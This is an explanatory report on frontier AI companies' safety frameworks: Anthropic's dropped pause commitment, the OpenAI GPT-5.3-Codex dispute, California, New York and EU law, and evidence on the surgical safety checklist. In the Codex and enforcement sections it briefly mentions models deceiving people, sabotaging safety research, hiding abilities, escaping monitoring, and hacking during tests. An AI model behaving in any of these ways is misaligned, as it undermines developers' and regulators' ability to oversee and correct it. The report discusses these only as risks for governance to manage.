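Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought the whole industry should take.

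Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only when it has a clear lead or when every competitor with such a model can make that argument. The promise doesn't cover a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic expects.

The old pause was always conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) points to a footnote in the first version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Many people still thought the pause was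 binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Until 2026, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them if rivals were lax. Now it promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead. It can therefore operate with weaker safeguards without invoking an escape clause, which would at least have required it to announce that something had gone wrong.

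Version 3.0 keeps part of the candour METR asked for in 2023. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risk, even if rivals' models are no safer. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

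### Would a strict rule have held?

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic to deny that its models had dangerous capabilities, because an admission could have forced it into very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict rule could therefore leave the public with a falsely reassuring picture of the danger. The company can be more frank if an admission has milder consequences.

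Later events give some support to this. In September 2026 Anthropic openly raised its estimate of the risk from its models' own misbehaviour and still released its new model. It had become easier to be frank about the risk, partly because less depended on the estimate.

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research centre GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but later gave it qualified approval. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option, and valued the Risk Reports especially because these cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

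They still objected that a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act, and they doubted that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought it could have made other promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, and that if the underlying problem is collective action, it should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

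Much of the disagreement comes from different views on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, so in their view the company gave up little. Someone who thought a pause was likely, or that the embarrassment of breaking the promise would have restrained Anthropic, will see a much greater loss. Nobody can settle this from the record, because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to decide whether to pause.

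Gallagher sees the episode as confirming a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that frontier developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate rules that reduce their returns for long. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave much the same explanation when he told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and wants an independent body to write the rules for everyone. Karnofsky and Gallagher agree that companies face this pressure, but disagree on whether a company may respond by withdrawing its promise.

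### After version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the April revisions mostly tightened it. The company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two competitive cases, without committing to do so. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction in general terms, as it had already done in its previous Risk Report, but reduced guaranteed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

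Anthropic also redefined the threshold for AI research twice. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding test. Suppose AI's effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. AI tools that only keep progress from slowing down don't meet this test, however slow progress would have been without them.

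Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but admitted that this had been hard to define. It is still adjusting the threshold, which also affects when outside review is required. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and review is compulsory for such models.

Anthropic has allowed more checking than its policy clearly required, as with METR's critical review of the first Risk Report, from February 2026. A threshold and a promised pause would have been simpler for METR to assess, but the report's argument was detailed enough for METR to find fault with it. Publishing that disagreement did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

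### Retreat among the leaders

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. For their safety frameworks, the reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. They found that companies rarely stated thresholds as numbers and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisers, and they judged xAI's thresholds to be in effect non-binding. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

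The grades average the opinions of seven experts, who weighted the evidence as they saw fit and did not all grade every subject. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this part of the Index, so its findings don't independently confirm SaferAI's. The institute is also an advocacy group, and another part of the Index records whether companies have endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

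The Index covers evidence up to June 3, two months before OpenAI stopped some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI did so under a framework that the reviewers had criticised for allowing it to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour. A weakened framework can evidently still lead to a halt, at least a short one. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped.

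Anthropic's retreat doesn't fit the usual account, in which practices decay as they spread. In the hospital study, early adopters tailored quality management to their needs, and late adopters took the standard form. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote the first policy and then gave up its central promise, citing its competitors' conduct. It would have faced the same pressure from those competitors even if none of them had copied its policy.

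Hollow copying may still have contributed. If the other frontier developers had adopted a firm commitment to pause along with the name, pausing would have put each of them at much less of a disadvantage, because their rivals would have had to stop at similar thresholds. Several developers instead adopted conditions they could interpret for themselves, or left out the halt to development. Pausing therefore still carried a competitive penalty in 2026 that the spread of these policies might have removed.

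Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. But some of the retreat came before Anthropic dropped the pause. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, in force by December 2025, already allowed the company to weigh its risk against competitors'. Anthropic had widened its own escape clause in October 2024, and DeepMind may have followed that example or responded to the same competition. The wording of the two policies isn't enough to tell which.

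## Company safety frameworks written into law

Until the end of 2025, a developer that broke or rewrote its own safety framework risked criticism but usually no legal penalty. California, New York and the European Union have since turned such frameworks into legal duties for the largest developers. All three let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so how much the law requires depends heavily on what each company writes.

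### Three versions of the duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

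The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the dangers of models used only inside the company. The company must describe its approach to each, but the law sets no standard for that approach. For example, a company could describe a very limited role for outside assessors. Once it has published the framework, however, failing to follow it is a violation.

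SB 53 also requires the companies it covers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model. A system card can serve as this summary, but these companies can no longer publish it weeks after the release, as Google and xAI did in 2025.

New York's RAISE Act started out more demanding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists reduced penalties among the changes.

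The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten subjects but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle them. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can write further rules. This office, which has no equivalent in California, may allow New York to demand more specific frameworks without passing another law.

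The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways.

Unlike either American law, the Code's chapter on severe risks, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows signatories to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves, but must justify them, make their risk tiers measurable and allow a margin for error. They must also give an unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. But they have to publish only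 a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

| | California | New York | EU, for signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement a year later |
| Public documents | Framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries where necessary |
| Documents for officials | Regular summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Full framework and a report on each model |
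| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a specialist office | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

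The European fine, which The Next Web reported when the Commission's powers began in August 2026, is far larger than the American ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million about every 26 minutes, while 3% of its revenue is $600 million. Several violations could raise the total in California, but the fine for a single violation would do little to such a company beyond embarrassing it.

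### Anthropic separates compliance from policy

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On December 19, 2025, it announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than submitting its existing Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while the RSP would remain a voluntary statement of what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

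Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* states that the thresholds in the RSP "map to required security and deployment mitigations". Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons therefore obliged it to add particular protections against misuse and theft. The compliance framework also sorts capabilities into tiers and describes the company's approach to safeguards, but Gallagher reports that it attaches no binding safeguards to those tiers. She calls it "significantly thinner" than the RSP.

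California's duty to comply applies to the document a company adopts as its legal framework. So when Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its RSP in February 2026, it was changing a policy it had placed outside that duty two months earlier. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, concludes that even the most safety-conscious company treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". But Anthropic's stated reason for the split is also plausible, because a company has less freedom to experiment with a policy if a mistake in carrying it out can lead to a lawsuit.

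The RSP still has some legal weight. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the ban is not limited to statements in the compliance framework. Anthropic may rewrite the RSP at any time, but it would risk a penalty for telling the public it was following the RSP when it knew it was not.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by failing to follow its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under that framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework as calling for special safeguards at this level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety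 research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI's system card supplied evidence for both sides. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

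OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this finding.

That defence relied on long-range autonomy, a capability for which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) shows that OpenAI's framework listed this capability as a research category, not as one of the dangers the company formally tracked. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

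Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release.

SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He said a company only has to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

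The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, which might cover OpenAI's claim that it had complied. That protection does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's text required. California's Attorney General, the only official who can bring such a case, would not confirm or deny an investigation. When Gallagher reviewed the case at least six weeks later, she mentioned no official ruling and noted that no independent body could settle such a dispute before a model's release.

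### OpenAI adopts two documents

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI made the same kind of split as Anthropic by publishing a *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes. OpenAI names it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

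The two documents treat cyberattacks as follows.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level | "Critical": the model can attack well-defended systems largely on its own | "Tier 3": essentially the same definition |
| Safeguards at that level | Strong safeguards during development and before release | "Appropriate" safeguards, with none specified for the tier |
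| Next level down | "High", the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex | "Tier 2": the model removes obstacles that limit the scale of cyberattacks |
| Safeguards against a misbehaving model at that level | Required, though OpenAI says only alongside long-range autonomy | None specified |

The legal document has no counterpart to the provision at the centre of the Codex dispute. If OpenAI released a similar model today, critics would find it much harder to show that it had broken its binding framework. OpenAI did not link the change to the dispute, and the approaching start of EU enforcement gave it another reason to write a document for regulators.

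In its legal framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment", and the legal framework covers internal use only in some cases. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra in August under its Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

The binding text is less detailed on safeguards, as critics say, but it is broader in other ways. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which was not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also promises to compare test results with performance levels set in advance. It gave no such level for its biology tests of o3 in 2025, though the new document does not publish the levels either. The AI Office may see more detail, because the public document is a summary of the one OpenAI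 prepares for the EU.

A compliance document can be specific. METR, which had compared the voluntary policies, also wrote a template for companies that needed a legal one. In an August 2025 version, included in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches the cyberattack tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most thieves. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who uses the model's advanced hacking abilities.

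METR cautioned that these safeguards might not be enough, and wrote that the template was not what it would recommend if there were no regulation. Still, the template gives an inspector a number to check and a list of measures to look for, while OpenAI's public text mostly lacks such details.

### How paperwork becomes compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happened after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work. The Act did not specify how employers had to comply, so personnel managers and lawyers created written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. These spread because they looked like compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that an employer treated people fairly.

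Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. Meyer and Rowan had described organisations that adopt structures to look legitimate, and Edelman added that courts can come to treat those structures as proof of the conduct they are meant to ensure.

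AI companies devised safety frameworks, and California legislators soon cited them as "an industry best practice" and then made them compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' most demanding AI bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, would have banned some deployments and required audits.

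The second part of Edelman's account fits SB 53 less well. An employer's complaint procedure could stand in for a separate legal duty not to discriminate. But the legislature openly made the company's own framework the standard in SB 53 and set no duty to keep catastrophic risk below a given level, so the framework has no such duty to displace. Because a company can be penalized for failing to act on the intentions it discloses, Stanford Law School goes too far in dismissing the result as "disclosure of intentions".

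The EU offers a better test of Edelman's theory. The Code sets a substantive condition, that risk be "acceptable", but doesn't quantify it, and officials cannot observe it directly. They will have to decide whether to accept a well-written framework or to examine the models and challenge the company's reasoning. The second option takes staff, so a smaller office would have more reason to accept the paperwork. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay enough to attract leading specialists.

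### What the law adds

Anthropic argues that, because of SB 53, companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. This improves on the voluntary system, under which xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without explaining why. A company that makes a material change to the framework required by law must now publish its reasons, and may have to defend them to journalists and legislators. But it can still make the change, and it doesn't have to explain changes to a separate voluntary policy.

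SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation, or a substantial danger to the public, to the authorities. These employees are the most likely to know if a company does not properly run a test described in its framework, so their reports could give outsiders information that no published framework provides.

Gallagher cites a defender of the loose wording, Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The record of AI testing supports this. If a law had named the hacking test that became too easy for Astra, companies would have had to keep running it after it stopped being useful. Gallagher agrees that officials should not write the technical standards, but she objects to letting the regulated companies write them. She points to American accounting,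 where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

Flexibility may also explain why having both a legally required document and a voluntary policy can be better than having one document. If breaking any promise in a company's most ambitious policy could lead to a penalty, its lawyers would have good reason to remove the hardest promises. Keeping that policy voluntary lets the company promise more than the law requires. Such promises can still affect decisions, as they did with Astra, but the company can withdraw them.

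Companies wrote fuller safety frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated theirs. It also says the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) called for a stronger law than SB 53, one that would make developers answer to a government agency with the power to act on their test results.

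### Enforcement so far

The public can see little of how California enforces its law. Reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records act, and the first annual summary, which will omit company names, is not due until January 1, 2027. New York's law takes effect the same day.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this clearly raises catastrophic risk. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests do not clearly fit either category. The EU Code requires signatories to report serious security breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

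By mid-October 2026, those break-ins and similar ones at OpenAI had reportedly led the European Commission to ask both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Such an investigation would show whether European officials check what companies do as well as what they write. Some lawyers argue that officials cannot do this here, because the AI Act exempts research and the models were still being tested.

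## The surgical safety checklist

The surgical safety checklist has 19 checks that an operating team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced it in 2008, and thousands of hospitals soon adopted it. The effects of its spread are better measured than those of any other practice in this comparison, because hospitals record how many patients die after surgery. Researchers have counted deaths in the first hospitals to use the checklist and in whole health systems that adopted it later. They have also watched operations to see whether the teams do the checks they report.

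### What the team does

The first pause comes before the anaesthetic, when at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, consent and procedure, and check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the difficult steps, the likely length of the operation and the expected blood loss, and the others raise their own concerns. The team also checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needle, sponge or instrument is missing, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

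Some of these items are simple facts, but others require a conversation. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient-safety research, thinks the conversation is the main purpose. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said the checklist should make everyone in the room feel personally responsible for safety, so that removing the correct kidney is not only the surgeon's concern. A team can tick every box without developing this shared sense of responsibility. Leape considered it a big change for operating rooms, where staff traditionally treat the surgeon as captain of the ship.

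### The first eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery in the same operating rooms afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

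These hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local project leader, the support of its managers and a full-time data collector. Staff learned about the checklist through lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the lead researchers visited every site. Each hospital adapted the checklist to its own routine and started in at most four operating rooms.

More consistent use of safety steps explains part of the improvement. In one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But one of the richer hospitals was already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of its patients. That figure did not change, yet the hospital's complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might account for this, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

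The study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from other causes of improvement. Haynes and colleagues thought it unlikely that care had improved so much by itself in under a year, but they accepted that staff might have done better because they knew they were being studied. In the four richer hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

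### A whole province adopts it

Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the results. From July 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used the rollout to measure the checklist's effect in ordinary hospitals. They compared three months of surgery before each hospital introduced the checklist with three months after, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

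The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The odds of dying were 9% lower with the checklist (95% confidence interval, 20% lower to 3% higher). Deaths in Ontario therefore did not fall by anything close to the half seen in the first study, but the checklist may have had a smaller benefit. If the drop in the death rate was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months.

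Ontario hospitals' reported use of the checklist never fell below 98% after June 2010. The hospitals that introduced it first did no better than those that introduced it later, unlike the early adopters of quality management in the United States. But all 101 hospitals started within about two years of each other, and 37 of them in the same month, so there were few early or late adopters to compare.

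### Three explanations

Atul Gawande, whose research team helped develop the checklist, argued in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study had measured results too soon. In a programme at American veterans' hospitals, deaths took three months to start falling and then fell every quarter for a year. This objection is fairly weak, because the Ontario researchers waited three months after each hospital introduced the checklist before they began counting, and they got similar results with longer and shorter periods. They could still have missed a change that took several years.

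Gawande also objected that many teams were probably not using the checklist at all. Ontario had not required team training, and nobody had independently tracked what happened in the operating rooms. He compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) offered a third explanation, that the first study had exaggerated the benefit. They pointed out that all the individual checks together could not be expected to halve deaths. North American hospitals had required many of those checks for years, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. The researchers also noted that critics had been quicker to blame Ontario's hospitals than to consider that the checklist might not work.

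As a rough calculation, suppose the checklist halves deaths when a team performs it fully and has no effect otherwise. Ontario's death rate fell by about 8.5%, so if poor use explains the result, teams performed the checklist fully in about 17% of operations. Even if deaths really fell by 20%, the most favourable figure in the confidence interval, full use would be only 40%, far below the 98% or more that the hospitals reported.

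### Reported use and observed use

Gawande cited British research in which almost all hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in just 9% of cases. Hospitals in Colorado had also described checklists as standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 direct observations at ten hospitals there and found that teams often did not fully follow the checklists.

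*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the recordings showed only 47%. Teams held the checklist's first two pauses in every operation and the last one in 80%. A hospital that counted only pauses would therefore have reported nearly perfect use, although teams were skipping about half the items. All the recordings came from a single operating room, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

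Reading the paperwork closely can be enough to reveal the problem. In another study of gynaecological surgery, *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, 93% of charts contained the form, but staff had filled in every item only 22% of the time.

These studies show that reported use of the checklist is a poor guide to actual use, but they don't show that fuller use would have saved lives in Ontario. The most often cited evidence that fuller use saves lives comes from a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of dying were 56% lower for patients with a completed checklist than for patients treated before the checklist was introduced, but no lower for patients with an incomplete one.

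However, the Dutch staff were most likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients were in the greatest danger. Patients with completed checklists would therefore have done better than the others even if the checklist had no effect. Statistical adjustment can remove only the part of this bias that comes from differences the hospital recorded between patients.

### A randomised trial in Norway

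Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, dealt with part of this problem by randomising the order in which five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist. In this design, called a stepped wedge, every group eventually gets the treatment, and the groups still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. The researchers could therefore check whether complications were falling everywhere or only where teams had the checklist.

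Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% when teams completed all three parts of the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. Nurses recorded full use in 73% of operations, which is lower than the figure Ontario's hospitals published and probably more accurate.

Critics objected that the 11.5% rate left out operations in which staff had skipped some or all of the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, called this a likely source of bias. But Haugen and colleagues also reported the rate for all operations after the checklist's introduction, which was 12.4%, so the exclusions explain little of the fall from 19.9%.

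A more serious weakness is that the mix of operations changed during the trial. Orthopaedic surgery, which had few complications, rose from 33% to 55% of operations. The researchers adjusted for this and still found that the odds of a complication were almost twice as high without the checklist, but that analysis again excluded operations with incomplete checklists. Based on the published figures, about 15% of those excluded operations led to complications. This is lower than the rate before the checklist, so either partial use helped or something else was also reducing complications.

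The trial is nonetheless better evidence than the eight-hospital study, and its results make it hard to argue that the checklist does nothing. They give much less support to the claim that it halves deaths. A smaller randomised trial, of 700 patients in India, had almost the opposite result, with fewer deaths but no fall in the overall complication rate. The surgical teams there knew which patients were in the checklist group, and may have treated the others differently or started doing the checks for everyone.

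### Hospitals that volunteered

In South Carolina, the checklist's originators tried to spread it without a government order. Any hospital in the state could join their twelve-part programme, which included team training, coaching and support from other hospitals. Participants had to form a leadership team of clinicians and executives. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), a study led by Haynes, compared the 14 hospitals that finished the programme with the other 44 in the state.

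Among patients who stayed in hospital after surgery, the death rate at the 14 hospitals fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At the other hospitals it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%, though that rise could be due to chance. The difference between the two changes is 0.75 percentage points, or about 22% of the starting rate. Deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before the programme began, which makes it less likely that the 14 were simply better hospitals.

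The hospitals that finished the programme may still have been about to improve anyway. Finishing a long voluntary programme takes motivated managers and staff, who probably change other things too. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, David Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out that deaths had not fallen across South Carolina as a whole. They called the checklist's reputation "a triumph of selection bias over rigorous implementation science", though they still wanted hospitals to use it because it benefits teamwork. Haynes and Gawande, arguing the other side, did not dispute that teams able to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well, but replied that motivated teams also need good tools.

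Scotland is a useful test because its national safety programme, which included the checklist, covered every acute hospital, not only those that volunteered. The programme ran for several years, with local champions in each hospital and continuing monitoring. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, reports that deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar trend among patients who did not have surgery. Deaths fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist. But the programme also included other measures, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement the checklist caused.

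### What successful programmes had in common

| Place | How hospitals came to use it | Support | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals | Joined a WHO study | Local leader, teaching, visits from researchers | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | Province required public reporting | Varied by hospital | 0.71% to 0.65%, possibly chance |
| Two Norwegian hospitals | Accepted an invitation to a trial | Standard lectures and materials | 1.6% to 1.0%, possibly chance |
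| 14 South Carolina hospitals | Volunteered | Twelve-part programme with coaching | 3.38% to 2.84% |
| Scotland | National programme | Local champions, continuing monitoring | Down 36.6% in relative terms |

The starting rates differ partly because the studies counted different patients. Most of Ontario's were day cases, for example, who rarely die.

Training has the best evidence of any single feature. Gawande reports that the veterans' programme, which taught the checklist in a one-day team course, cut deaths by 18% across 74 hospitals compared with other hospitals. But 97 of Ontario's 101 hospitals had some special programme or education for staff, so a training programme is evidently not enough. The Ontario study did not record how long the training lasted or whether surgeons attended.

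The case for local adaptation is weaker. The pilot hospitals and the Norwegian hospitals all adapted the checklist to their own work. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised use from 30% to 96% of operations in two years by customising the checklist and clarifying who should do what, but these figures don't measure patients' health. In Ontario, results did not vary much with the version of the checklist, though only nine hospitals were known to have written their own.

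The pilot study, South Carolina and Scotland all had committed leaders. Their influence is the hardest to isolate, because hospitals with such leaders are also more likely to volunteer, train their staff and finish introducing the checklist. None of these studies tested a single feature by giving it to some hospitals and not others, so the evidence favours the whole package over a mandate alone but doesn't show which part matters most.

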